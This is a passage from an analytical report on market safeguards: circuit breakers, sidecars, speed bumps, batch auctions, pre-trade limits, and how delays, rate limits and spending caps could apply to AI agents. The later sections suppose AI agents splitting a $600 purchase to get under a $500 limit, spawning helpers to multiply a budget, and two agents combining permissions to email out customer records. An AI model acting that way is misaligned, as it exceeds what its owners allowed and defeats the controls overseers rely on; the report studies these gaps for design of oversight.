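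The halts had different causes. The one on 8 June followed a slump in US chip shares and a strong US jobs report that raised fears about interest rates, according to The Korea Times' *KRX issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026). On 7 July investors doubted that record AI-related earnings would last, according to CNA's *South Korea's KOSPI tumbles 8%, triggering circuit breakers for sixth time* (2026). The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026) linked the seventh halt, on 13 July, to new strikes between the United States and Iran. Under the same headline, The Korea Times attributed the eighth, on 29 July, to scepticism about technology companies' spending on AI. In November investors worried that the Democrats' victory in the US midterm elections might slow the building of data centres. The exchange applied the same 8% rule each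 time without needing to diagnose the cause, which is the main attraction of error-controlled regulation.

Prices followed no single pattern after the halts, so individual days can be chosen to support either praise or criticism of them. On 23 June trading stopped at 2:33 p.m. with KOSPI down 8.07%, according to 뉴스토마토's *코스피 8% 급락에 서킷브레이커…올해 네번째 발동* (2026). The index ended that day about 10% down, then rebounded over the next two days. On 26 June, after another halt, it recovered some of its loss and finished between 5% and 6% down, according to 김's *하루 만에 상승폭 다시 반납한 코스피… 올해만 5번째 서킷브레이커* (2026). Kosdaq closed more than 7% down after its October halt, close to the level at which trading had stopped, and was up 5.27% the following afternoon, according to The Korea Times' *KRX issues buy-side sidecar amid KOSDAQ's sharp increase* (2026).

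KOSPI fell 41%, from about 8,930 at the close on 25 June to 5,241.55 on 4 December, despite about half a dozen halts. This isn't evidence against the halts, because they are meant to interrupt a panic and can't raise the value of Korean chipmakers.

Critics have been harder on the sidecar. By 25 November, the exchange had used it 62 times on KOSPI in 2026, compared with 60 times in the previous 24 years, according to 이데일리's *하루 만에 4700선 밀린 코스피…올해 사이드카, 24년치 넘었다* (2026). On 4 December, the exchange used it again to suspend program selling on both KOSPI and Kosdaq, according to 이데일리's *코스피·코스닥 동반 매도 사이드카…5~6%대 급락 중* (2026), bringing the KOSPI total to at least 63.

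Critics in Lee's article say that orders pile up during the five-minute pause and flood in afterwards, and that traders hurry to sell as futures approach the 5% mark. They also doubt that five minutes is long enough to change anyone's mind. In late July, a sidecar took effect early in the day, but prices kept falling and a full halt followed. *Do South Korea's sidecars still serve purpose?* (Im, 2026) adds that the trigger does not distinguish a real disruption from a brief gap between futures and share prices, or from one large program trade. The current rules date from 2001, when high-frequency trading was much less common.

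Shin Se-don, an emeritus economics professor whom Lee quotes, replies that the market had overheated and had to come down, and that nobody complained while prices were rising abnormally. This is a fair answer to people who blame the sidecar for the fall, but it gives no reason to think that the sidecar helps. The sidecar helps if program trades carry less of a futures swing into share prices while it is in force. We can't tell this from the number of sidecars. The number does show that a 5% move in the futures, an emergency when the exchange chose the threshold, had become fairly ordinary by 2026.

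The United States had its own sidecar from 1988 to 1999. It dropped the rule after the SEC found that trading halts could interfere with price discovery, the process by which trading reveals what shares are worth.

### Why the studies disagree

Most findings in favour of trading halts come from organisations that run or supervise markets. A working group of US exchanges and trading firms reviewed the four halts of March 2020 and reported in 2021 that the mechanism had worked as intended and that the pauses appeared to have calmed the market without doing harm. The World Federation of Exchanges, the industry's trade association, also supports halts. These findings deserve slightly less weight because exchanges would find it awkward to conclude that their own halts make crashes worse.

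Researchers at ESMA, which runs no exchange, also reached broadly favourable conclusions when they studied halts in single securities on European venues. ESMA still has some stake in the answer, because EU law requires those venues to be able to halt trading. Benjamin Clapham, an academic in Frankfurt, is harder to suspect of self-interest, and his study of 3,271 trading interruptions was also favourable on the whole.

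The unfavourable findings come mainly from academic economists, including Chen and colleagues. An older study, *Volume, Volatility, and New York Stock Exchange Trading Halts* (1994) by Charles Lee, Mark Ready and Paul Seguin, compared halts in single shares with "pseudohalts", periods when a share's price had moved by a similar amount at the same time of day but trading had continued. On the first full trading day after a real halt, volume was 230% higher than after a pseudohalt, and volatility 50% to 115% higher.

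Both camps could be right about their own numbers. Suppose a share's volatility has jumped to 5 times its normal level. Bursts of volatility fade by themselves, so assume that an hour later it would be 3 times normal without a halt and 3.5 times normal with one. A researcher who compares the periods before and after the halt would find that volatility fell by 30% and conclude that halts calm markets. If another researcher knew what would have happened without the halt, they would find that the halt left volatility 17% higher.

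Comparing before and after has a further weakness if there is a magnet effect. Some of the initial 5 may come from traders who sold because they expected the halt, so a researcher would be crediting the halt with ending a rush of selling that it helped to start.

Lee, Ready and Seguin tried to find out what would have happened without a halt, but their pseudohalts are imperfect comparisons. The exchange usually halted trading in a share for a reason, such as important news on its way, and that news could have kept the price moving afterwards with or without a halt. They adjusted for press coverage and still found an effect, but press coverage is a rough measure of how important the news is.

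The problem is worse for market-wide halts, because every share stops at once. When US trading halted on the morning of 9 March 2020, no S&P 500 shares kept trading for comparison. Comparing days when the index fell 6.9% with days when it fell 7.1% doesn't solve this, because traders were expecting a halt on the 6.9% days too, so the magnet effect, if it is real, affected both. An exchange could learn more about halts in single shares by randomly assigning them slightly different thresholds, though companies might object to being in the experiment.

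Without such an experiment, the strongest case for halts is probably still the five-second pause in the E-mini in 2010. Buy orders had nearly run out, few investors had changed their minds about what US companies were worth, and the price rose once new orders arrived. When investors have new reasons to sell, as they did for much of 2026 in Korea, a pause helps much less, and a second threshold just below the first may do harm.

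### Triggering on volatility

One proposal is to halt trading when prices become too volatile, regardless of how far they have fallen. Volatility could be measured as the typical size of an index's minute-to-minute moves over the last ten minutes. Suppose one index falls steadily by 7% over the first five hours of the trading day, or about 0.02% a minute, while another jumps up or down by 0.5% every minute and ends the day where it began. The US rule would halt trading only in the first case, and a volatility trigger would halt it only in the second. The volatility trigger seems more sensible, because a steady fall suggests that sellers can still find buyers, while violent swings suggest that the order book is nearly empty.

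A volatility trigger might also weaken the magnet effect. With a price threshold, traders can see exactly how far the price is from a halt and try to sell before it gets there. A volatility trigger isn't tied to a particular price, but traders can calculate volatility too, and if they rush to sell when it gets high, they push it higher. The magnet effect could then return in a form that is harder to see.

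Hong Kong already has a rule that lies between the two. As Lee describes it, the exchange compares the price of a major share with its price five minutes earlier, so a slow decline does not trigger the rule. After a sudden move, trading continues for five minutes, but only within a fixed price band. Investors can still sell during that time if they accept a price inside the band and find a buyer, which should give them less reason to rush to sell before the rule is triggered.

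A volatility trigger would still need a threshold, and Korea's experience with the sidecar shows how quickly a threshold can become outdated. One set in a quiet year would have halted KOSPI trading repeatedly in 2026. The exchange could set the threshold relative to recent weeks' volatility, but the rule would then allow larger swings the longer a crisis lasted.

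## What does slowing trades and messages achieve?

A speed bump slows orders or messages slightly throughout the trading day, unlike a trading halt, which takes effect only when prices cross a threshold. Exchanges introduced speed bumps to end races between fast traders, a much smaller problem than a crash. Some researchers now want delays for AI agents too, but mostly to give someone time to step in. A delay long enough to end races between traders is usually far too short for that.

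### A race for an out-of-date price

A large company's shares trade in many places at once. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) reports that the United States had 16 exchanges and more than 50 other trading venues at the time. When the price changes on one venue, offers waiting on the others are out of date until someone updates them.

Suppose a share trades at about $10 on two venues. On the second, a market maker (a firm whose business is offering both to buy and to sell) has offered 1,000 shares at $10.01. A big purchase on the first venue raises the price to $10.03. The market maker sends a message to cancel its offer, and nine other fast firms send orders to buy at $10.01. All ten saw the change at the same moment and have equally good equipment, but the exchange's computer handles messages one at a time. One time in ten, the cancellation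 is handled first. Otherwise, one of the nine firms buys the 1,000 shares for two cents less than each is now worth and makes $20 at the market maker's expense. Buying at an outdated price in this way is called sniping, or latency arbitrage.

The market maker loses $18 per race on average. If there is one race for every fifty ordinary trades of 1,000 shares, it has to earn an extra 36 cents on each ordinary trade to recover the loss, so investors who took no part in the race pay for it. Any firm that became slightly faster than the others would win every time, until the others caught up and the odds returned to one in ten. This is why trading firms have bought microwave links and space on rooftops near exchanges. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, blame the design of the market rather than the traders. An exchange that handles messages one by one always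 rewards whoever is first, even if everyone has the same information.

### What the races cost in London

An exchange's order book doesn't show who lost a race, because an order that arrives too late doesn't change the book. Aquilina and colleagues studied nine weeks of the London Stock Exchange's full message records from autumn 2015, which include failed attempts to buy or cancel. Two of them, Aquilina and O'Neill, worked for the UK's financial regulator, which had the legal power to demand these records.

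The average share in the FTSE 100, an index of the largest UK companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second). In about 4% of races, the winner's message reached the exchange slightly later than the loser's, but the exchange happened to process it first. An average race was worth about £2, but races made up about 22% of trading volume. Six firms won 82% of the races.

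They put the cost to other traders at 0.53 basis points, or about 53 pence on £10,000 of shares traded outside races. The total cost of trading immediately was a little over £3 on the same amount, so ending the races would cut that cost by about 17%. They estimated that about $5 billion a year was at stake worldwide.

The counts are more reliable than the estimates of what reform would save, though they depend on how close together messages must be to qualify as a race. Under the loosest definition, the share of volume rises to 44%. The 17% estimate was calculated, not measured in a trial, and it assumes that market makers would pass on their savings. The worldwide figure is also extrapolated from one exchange. Budish had proposed a remedy for these races six years earlier, so he had some stake in finding that they matter.

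### IEX's coil of fibre

IEX, a US exchange, sends incoming orders through a coil of fibre-optic cable, which delays them by 350 microseconds. That is about a thousandth of the time it takes to blink, according to *A NYSE Speed Bump You Weren’t Aware Of*. Bollerman, who co-founded IEX, wrote the piece while IEX was applying to become an exchange.

The delay protects pegged orders, whose price automatically follows the best price across the US market. In IEX's example, a pegged order is waiting to buy at $10.00 when the best bid elsewhere drops to $9.99. A fast trader sees the drop and sends IEX an order to sell at $10.00. IEX normally needs about 300 microseconds to learn of a price change and update its pegged orders, so the pegged order has moved to $9.99 by the time the trader's order comes out of the coil. IEX can update the pegged order first because the coil doesn't delay the prices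 it receives from other exchanges or its own updates.

An ordinary order at a fixed price gets no such protection. Its owner has to send a cancellation through the same coil as the sniper's order, so the same race takes place 350 microseconds later.

In 2020 the SEC allowed IEX to extend the protection to displayed orders. The decision (Federal Register, 2020) describes a formula that uses other exchanges' quotes to estimate whether the best price is about to move. When a move looks imminent, IEX shifts the protected orders to a less exposed price. IEX reported that this signal was on for an average of 1.64 seconds per stock per day, or 0.007% of trading hours, yet 33.7% of the orders that could trade immediately arrived in that time. Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, objected that these orders might include small investors' purchases or large orders sent to every exchange at once.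 The objection is fair, because timing alone doesn't reveal why someone traded. Still, it's hard to see how a third of these orders could arrive in so little of the day unless many traders were reacting to the same thing.

The formula forecasts only the next two milliseconds, and a wrong forecast moves an order by just a cent. IEX cites research by Edwin Hu, an SEC economist, who found that after IEX became an exchange, trading quality improved for the shares that had traded there most. This evidence may be selective, since IEX chose which research to cite.

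### Delaying only some traders

TSX Alpha, a Canadian exchange, introduced a one-sided delay on 21 September 2015. It held most orders for a random time between one and three milliseconds. Traders who posted large enough offers and waited for others to accept them could enter and cancel those offers without delay.

This protects market makers from snipers, but it also lets them avoid trading with ordinary investors. Suppose a pension fund wants 3,000 shares and three exchanges each have 1,000 on offer at the best price. Its broker sends orders to all three at once. The first two trades go through immediately. Fast traders on Alpha, the third exchange, see those trades, guess that more buying is coming and cancel their offers while the fund's last order is still waiting. The fund gets 2,000 shares and has to pay more for the rest.

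Chen, Foley and colleagues (2017) found in *The Value of a Millisecond* that the change made things worse on other exchanges. Traders on Alpha could avoid the large orders that move prices, so market makers elsewhere met more of these orders and lost an extra 0.21 to 0.31 cents per share to the price moves. The gap between the best buying and selling prices across the market widened by 0.24 cents. (This is not the Chen who modelled circuit breakers.)

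Alpha also changed its fees that day, which could have caused part of the effect. To separate the effect of the fees from that of the exemption, Chen and colleagues compared Alpha with CX-2, an exchange with nearly identical fees. Trading cost about the same on both when Alpha had no exempt offers waiting, and the large differences appeared only when it did. This is good evidence that the exemption mattered on Alpha itself.

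The effect on the rest of the market is less certain. Anderson, Andrews and colleagues (2018), in *Speed Segmentation on Exchanges*, used regulatory data on the same change and found no material rise in market-wide trading costs, compared either with the past or with similar US shares. They worked for the Bank of Canada and the investment industry's self-regulator, and point out that their data identified small investors' orders more reliably. That helps show where those orders went, but it can't explain the disagreement about market-wide spreads, because spreads can be measured without knowing who placed the orders.

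One-sided delays don't remove the reward for speed either, since a trader has to be fast to use the exemption. *Do speed bumps curb low-latency trading?* (2019) describes a laboratory market where participants could pay for faster technology. One-sided delays reduced their spending on speed by only 20% on average. By November 2023, Alpha had replaced its random delay with a fixed one-millisecond delay, according to TSX (2023). With a fixed delay, a broker can send Alpha's part of a large order a millisecond early so that all the parts arrive together.

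### An auction every tenth of a second

Budish and colleagues propose replacing continuous trading with frequent batch auctions. The exchange would collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then match them at a single price, as in the auctions that end trading halts.

In the race for the 1,000 shares, the market maker would now usually have time to cancel. If it didn't, the nine snipers would be in the same auction, where a bid of $10.01 would lose to a bid of $10.02, so they would bid the price up to about $10.03, which is what the shares are worth. A trader who is 5 microseconds faster than a rival benefits from that speed only if the news comes so late that one order makes the auction and the other misses it. With 100,000 microseconds between auctions, this happens about once in 20,000 times.

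Investors would wait up to a tenth of a second, which few would notice. Prices would also not change between auctions. *Fundamental Market Design as a Layer of AI-Agent Alignment* (Inverso, Tuosto and Žunić, 2026) identifies this as the main drawback. It matters most to firms that trade related assets elsewhere and need to know the current price of each.

### How long an overseer needs

To stop sniping of pegged orders, IEX only has to delay traders slightly longer than the 300 microseconds it takes to update its own prices. A person who has to notice a problem, understand it and decide what to do may need five minutes, a million times as long. An AI model that checks other agents' actions falls in between. According to *Agentic Trading* (2026), even lightweight language models take hundreds of milliseconds to respond, and those that reason before they act take seconds.

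| Delay | Length | What can react in that time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IEX speed bump | 350 microseconds | The exchange's own repricing program |
| TSX Alpha in 2015 | 1 to 3 milliseconds | Fast traders' programs |
| Batch auction | Up to 100 milliseconds | Most conventional trading programs |
| Hypothetical short hold | 10 seconds | An AI model that checks the action |
| Hypothetical long hold | 5 minutes or more | A person who is already watching |

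A speed bump like IEX's, which delays orders by 350 microseconds, would have made no practical difference on 6 May 2010, when the selling program had been running for thirteen minutes before the CME paused trading. Longer delays can slow a spiral as well as allow more time to respond. If each round of trading and reacting takes 10 milliseconds, an extra 350 microseconds slows the spiral by 3.5%, while an extra second slows it about a hundredfold. As the overshoot calculation showed, slower growth reduces the final loss as much as a faster response does. But delaying everyone also holds up the buyers who would end the fall.

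Delaying actions gives an overseer time to stop the whole queue if something looks wrong, but it doesn't let them check every action when actions arrive faster than they can review them. If agents submit 1,000 actions a minute and each waits five minutes, the queue holds 5,000 actions after the first five minutes, and actions then leave it as fast as they enter. A person who needs 30 seconds per action can check only ten in five minutes. Checking every action would require fewer actions or an automated checker.

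### Delays, limits and charges for AI agents

AI agents already reward speed too. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market where AI assistants bought services from businesses, replying first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. Even GPT-4.1, the model least prone to this bias, took the first proposal 60% of the time in one test and the third 13.3% of the time. A business in that market could gain more by replying faster than by charging less. Those models are now old, but models must still pass a check for this bias before *PriceBench* (2026), a test of booking agents, measures their preferences.

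A marketplace could deal with this race much as a batch auction does, by holding proposals for about ten seconds and then delivering them together in random order. Inverso and colleagues argue more generally that agents may learn to race or stall if a market's rules reward it, however well each agent is designed. They report no experiment, but the simulated businesses would have had an incentive to race.

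*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, suggests giving overseers time by requiring a delay between an agent's decision and its effect on the market. In one of its examples, many shopping agents all switch to whichever insurer or energy company has just cut its price. The company raises its price in response, and the agents all switch again.

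If 100,000 agents decide to switch at noon, a fixed one-hour delay moves the rush to one o'clock without making it smaller. The company gets an hour's warning if it can see the waiting requests. Random delays spread over a day would reduce the rush to about 4,200 switches an hour, and agents whose turn came later could check the new price before switching.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, proposes a graduated response when transactions between agents suddenly become much more frequent. The system would first raise the cost of transactions or limit how many requests the fastest agents can make, and would pause everything only if necessary. A rate limit reduces the number of actions an overseer has to deal with, which a delay alone doesn't do. If an agent limited to ten actions a minute goes wrong, it can take at most 50 actions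 in the five minutes an overseer takes to respond.

Tomašev and colleagues also suggest a tiny tax on each interaction, modelled on taxes on financial transactions, because agents can otherwise send huge numbers of messages for almost nothing. At a tenth of a cent per message, a shopping agent that sends 200 messages to buy a television would pay 20 cents, while one that sends 10 million would pay $10,000. The tax deters only actions worth less to the agent than the tax. A tenth of a cent won't stop a thousand agents that are each trying to get $50,000 out of a failing bank, so the tax would work better against spam than against panics.

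Neither group has tested these measures on a working agent market, so the evidence for them comes mostly from exchanges and from arithmetic.

### What waiting costs

The cost of waiting depends on how quickly the situation changes. Suppose a share price typically moves 0.1% in a minute, and its moves are random, so their typical size grows with the square root of time. On a $10,000 order, the typical move is about 2 cents during IEX's delay and about $22 during a five-minute one. A market maker that can't change its price for five minutes will lose money to anyone who can see which way the price moves before trading. It would have to charge far more for each trade or stop offering to trade. A shopper who waits five minutes to buy a television loses almost nothing, because television prices change slowly.

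Delays also add up. A five-minute wait at every step of a 40-step task would add over three hours, and people use agents largely to save time. It makes more sense to delay only the steps that affect other people, such as a payment, and let the agent compare products at full speed.

A delay may also drive traders to other marketplaces. Alpha's share of Canadian trading fell from nearly 15% to around 4% in the week after it introduced its delay, then recovered to 8% or 9% by December, though its new fees probably drove some traders away too. Agents' owners could also switch marketplaces, and Tomašev and colleagues warn that careful agents could lose business to careless ones because safety checks take time. A securities regulator could keep traders from switching by imposing the same delay on every exchange. Nobody can impose one on all the agents that deal with each other on the open internet,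 which Reid and colleagues describe as having no central governing authority.

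## Do limits on each participant bound the total harm?

A cap can limit a loss that nobody has noticed, unlike a delay, which helps only if someone uses the extra time. In financial markets, most caps are pre-trade controls, which block orders that would break a limit. US and EU rules require trading firms to have them. Properly connected, these controls limit what one firm can do, but not what many firms, or many AI agents, can do together.

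### What the rules require

Some US brokers used to let customers send unchecked orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) ended this practice, called naked access, with Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule. The SEC imagined a faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If the broker took two minutes to notice, the program would already have sent orders worth $720 million.

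Under the rule, a broker must limit the total exposure of each customer and of its own trading, and automatically reject orders that would exceed the limit. It must also reject orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size, or because they duplicate earlier ones. The broker chooses the amounts.

The broker has to count orders when it sends them, without waiting to see whether they trade. Suppose a customer with a $1 million limit sends twenty orders of $100,000 within a millisecond. If the broker counted only completed trades, its total might still be zero when the last order arrived, and all twenty would pass. A broker that counts orders as they go out stops after the tenth. (It may discount orders that are unlikely to trade, if it has a reasonable model of how often that happens.)

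The rule, reprinted in Nasdaq's *Market Access Rule 15c3-5*, requires these checks to be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". The broker's chief executive must certify every year that the checks comply. SEC staff added in *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) that a broker may use another company's risk software only if that company is independent of the customer.

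The EU's technical standard, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), sets out the limits in more detail. A firm must have price collars, which block orders outside a set price range, and maximums for the value and size of an order and for the number of messages it sends. It must also have a throttle that switches off a trading strategy after a set number of repetitions, until a designated employee switches it back on. If the firm still wants to send an order that its controls have blocked, its risk managers must verify the order and a designated person must authorise it.

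The standard also requires a kill switch that can immediately cancel any or all of the firm's unexecuted orders on every venue. The switch can't reverse completed trades. Trading venues must also have a kill switch and limit how many orders each member sends per second, according to the rules on Better Regulation.

ESMA found that most firms had pre-trade controls, but that their practices often diverged and were not always robust (Regulation Tomorrow, *ESMA concludes CSA on pre-trade controls under MiFID II*, 2025). In February, ESMA (2026) published guidance to help national supervisors apply the rules more consistently.

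### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. It lost more than $460 million in one morning because of a fault in its order router, a program that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges (SEC, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, 2013).

The router still contained code for a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop it once it had traded enough shares to fill a customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere in the router's code and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked. In late July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange program that was about to start. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician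 failed to install the new code on one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

On 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but on the eighth server the setting switched on Power Peg, which kept sending orders for shares Knight had already bought or sold. In about 45 minutes, 212 small customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and had sold $3.15 billion of other shares it didn't own and would have to buy back.

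Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. When the trouble started, the technology team looked for the cause while the router kept trading. At one point the team removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which switched on Power Peg there too.

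The unwanted shares accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected this limit to the router. Senior staff could see the position growing on a monitoring screen, but the screen didn't show the limit and lagged when trading was heavy. Knight's own review had concluded that its controls satisfied the Market Access Rule. The SEC disagreed, and Knight paid $12 million in the first case under the rule (SEC, 2013).

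### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

A trader at Citigroup in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares but typed 58 million into the box for the number of units of a share index instead of the box for the value, according to the UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024). One unit cost about $7,684, so the basket came to $444 billion, spread over 349 stocks. The trader checked a figure on the screen, but a price feed was down and the system had substituted a price of −1, so the screen showed −58,000,000, which looked right.

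The software had soft blocks, which a trader could override, and hard blocks, which a trader could not. The basket set off 711 warnings, of which 65 were hard blocks, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the bank's other UK regulator. The warnings all appeared in one window that showed only the first 18 lines, and the trader overrode the soft blocks without scrolling down. The hard blocks removed every order for a single stock that exceeded $2 billion or 200 million shares, and these orders totaled $248 billion. Another window then showed that the remaining orders were worth about $196 billion, and the trader clicked OK.

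An execution program received $189 billion of these orders and started selling them in small pieces scheduled over the rest of the day. Other controls suspended most of the orders as they traded, but $24.6 billion of them remained active. Two teams were supposed to be monitoring. One didn't act on 284 alerts about large orders, while calling trading desks within the firm to find out why the market was falling. The other team's system filtered out most of the alerts, and the team sent an email 20 minutes after the trader had spotted the mistake and cancelled everything.

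By then, about 14 minutes after the order, Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares. Within the first five minutes, an index of European shares outside the UK fell to just over 4% below its previous close. The bank lost $48 million, and the two regulators fined it about £62 million.

### Which limits would have worked

| Limit on | Knight | Citigroup |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Price | A 9.5% limit didn't cover orders that arrived before the market opened | A 15% limit suspended 8 orders; a 5% limit would have suspended more |
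| Size of each order | Little use, since the average trade was about 100 shares | Limits per stock removed $248 billion of the $444 billion |
| Repetition | Would have stopped the router early | No use, since the trader sent the basket only once |
| Total | A $2 million limit existed but didn't block orders | A $4 billion limit existed in New York but not in London |

A working limit on the total would have contained both errors. Knight's unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so a $2 million limit would have blocked further orders within about a second. Knight lost roughly 7 cents per dollar of its final positions, and at that rate a $2 million position would have cost it $140,000. In London, the New York desk's $4 billion limit would have rejected the whole basket. That limit would still have allowed a $3 billion mistake, about fifty times what the trader intended.

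Citigroup's $2 billion limit was far too weak because it applied to each stock separately. A basket of 349 stocks, each just under the limit, could be worth almost $700 billion. The bank later lowered the limit to $250 million, but that still allows a basket of $87 billion. The $4 billion limit on whole baskets that it also added in London therefore matters much more.

The slow selling schedule probably limited the damage in London as much as any cap did. Caps can also become outdated. Citigroup had raised its price limit from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, and didn't review it until after the mistake.

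A cap, like a halt, works even if nobody knows what caused the error. Knight's error came from code it had stopped using nine years earlier, and Citigroup's came from a number entered in the wrong box, but the same kind of limit would have worked in both cases.

But the protection a cap gives depends on what it measures. Someone who can spend at most $10,000 on shares can't lose more than that, but someone who borrows $10,000 of shares and sells them loses $20,000 if the price triples. A $10,000 cap that resets every day allows $300,000 of spending in 30 days. A limit on Citigroup's own losses wouldn't have protected an investor who sold while prices were down 4%.

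### A thousand agents within their limits

Suppose 1,000 separately owned AI agents can each sell up to $10,000 of the same stock, and buyers will take $2 million of it before the price collapses. If all the agents sell the maximum at once, they offer $10 million, five times what buyers will take, although none has exceeded its limit. The price holds only if no more than 200 of them sell the maximum.

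How often this goes wrong depends on whether the agents act alike. Say each of the 1,000 agents has a 10% chance of selling on a given day. On average, 100 of them sell, for a total of $1 million. If they decide independently, the number of sellers will nearly always be between 70 and 130, and the market will be fine. If they all decide alike, all 1,000 will sell on about one day in ten, and none will sell on the other days. An owner who watches only her own agent would see the same behaviour in both cases.

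A cap of $2,000 per agent would keep the total safe whatever the agents do. But it would block most of a $10,000 sale on an ordinary day, when the market could easily absorb it. If another 1,000 agents arrived, the cap would have to fall to $1,000. A regulator who doesn't know how many agents there are can't set the cap.

The SEC cited the Flash Crash as an example of how fast markets can move, but its Market Access Rule doesn't cover futures, where the crash began. Even if it did, a limit suited to the mutual fund company's size might well have allowed its sale, which was deliberate. Limits on holdings wouldn't have restrained the fast traders much either, because they never held many contracts.

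### Spending limits for AI agents

The simplest cap on an AI agent is a separate account with a limited sum, which some retail brokers already offer. Payment companies are working on more flexible caps. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, relies on digitally signed instructions, called mandates, to show what a user has authorised.

A user might ask an agent to buy two concert tickets as soon as they go on sale, for no more than $1,000. The agent repeats the task back, and the user confirms it, for instance with a fingerprint. This creates an open mandate, which contains the conditions but no particular purchase. When the agent finds suitable tickets, it closes the mandate by tying it to a specific purchase. The shop gets a mandate that covers the goods, and the payment companies get a linked one that covers the amount and payment method. Signatures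 on the mandates let the shop and the payment companies check that nobody has changed the conditions. The agent can still buy tickets for the wrong night within the $1,000 limit.

Google has donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for signing in online, and released version 0.2, which adds payments made while the user is away. Mastercard has contributed a related system called Verifiable Intent. According to Nishant Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, it gives shops, card networks and banks evidence of what the user approved, so they don't have to rely on one company's private logs. The alliance is still turning these contributions into standards. PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* calls the infrastructure for such purchases largely untested.

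AP2 is less strict than the Market Access Rule about who holds the controls. The rule bars a US broker from handing its financial checks to the customer they are meant to restrain. With AP2, the company that provides the shopping agent may also provide the screen where the user approves the mandate and the service that supplies the payment details. But the bank that issued the card can still refuse a payment, and the card's credit limit covers every purchase on it, whichever agent makes it.

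Owners can also give an agent narrow permissions, such as reading a calendar but not sending email, or cap the computing it uses. A cap stops an agent stuck in a loop, but it does little to limit the damage from a single action, because deleting a company's database may take only one command.

### Delegation and splitting

An agent can pass parts of its task to other agents. If an agent with a $10,000 spending limit starts ten helpers, each with its own $10,000 limit, the helpers alone can spend $100,000. The original limit holds only if the helpers' budgets come out of the first agent's $10,000.

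The SEC allows brokers to divide a customer's limit in this way. If a customer has a $1 million limit and uses five exchanges, the broker can allow $200,000 on each. This is safe but wasteful, since the broker can't raise the limit on one exchange even if the customer isn't using the others. A customer with no trades on the other four still can't trade $300,000 on the fifth.

People also split orders to fit under a limit, often for innocent reasons. In May 2018 a European exchange rejected a Citigroup order because it exceeded the exchange's €20 million limit on single orders. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority, staff split the order in two and resubmitted it. The first part, to buy 2 million shares at any price, reached the closing auction, but the second part and a matching sell order didn't. The price jumped, then fell back the next morning, and the bank lost $2.7 million.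 The bank concluded in an internal review that the software should have been able to split such orders. An AI agent that can't make a $600 purchase because of a $500 limit might likewise split it into two $300 purchases.

Individually valid permissions can also combine into a chain of actions that nobody authorised, as de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero of the bank Santander's AI lab point out in *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (2026). Suppose one agent may read customer records but not send email, while another may send email but not read the records. If the first can message the second, together they can email the records to anyone.

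They also prove that every part of a system can pass its own check while the whole breaks a rule. In their example, lending programs subtract points when they are unsure about an applicant. With invented numbers, two applicants each deserve 70 points, but one loses 4 and the other, who has a short credit history, loses 12. If the pass mark is 60, only the first gets a loan. Every program treats equal scores equally, which is all its check requires, yet people with short credit histories get fewer loans. A single program would produce the same disparity, so the problem here is that the check measures the wrong quantity, more than that agents affect each other.

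### What a limit on the total would need

To limit the 1,000 agents to $2 million of sales, someone would have to keep a running total and pass every sale through a gate that approves it and deducts it from the remaining allowance in a single step. If the gate checked first and deducted later, two agents could both use the last $10,000. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues propose similar conditions for controlling a population of agents, as a hypothesis for others to test. All important actions must pass through points that can block them, the collective harm must be measurable, and the response must come before serious damage.

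Limits per owner also require knowing which agents belong to whom. Otherwise, an owner with a $10,000 limit could get around it by registering fifty agents. The EU standard requires trading firms to trace each order to the algorithm and the trader, desk or client behind it. US brokers can limit groups to some extent. According to SEC staff, when a broker's client is another broker, the limit applies to the combined trading of that client's customers, not to each customer separately. But the Market Access Rule doesn't limit total trading across all brokers.

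When agents want to sell more than the limit allows, someone has to divide the allowance among them. If the first 200 agents can sell $10,000 each and the other 800 nothing, agents have a reason to race each other, and to sell early in case the allowance runs out. This would be another magnet effect. Letting each agent sell $2,000 avoids the race, but the gatekeeper would first have to wait to find out how many want to sell, as in an auction.

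The safe total also changes with liquidity. A limit that was sensible on the morning of the Flash Crash would have been far too high that afternoon, when buy orders for the E-mini had nearly run out. The EU standard requires each firm to adjust its risk limits as liquidity changes, and whoever set a limit on the total would have to do the same for the whole market.

Who could keep a count of the total depends on who governs the agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish agents that one organisation controls, agents from several organisations that share a set of rules, and agents on the open internet. A company can keep a count for its own agents, and a marketplace can count the sales made on it. On the open internet, an agent that one marketplace turns away can sell on another, and neither marketplace's count includes all the sales.

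## Which automated actions can be undone?

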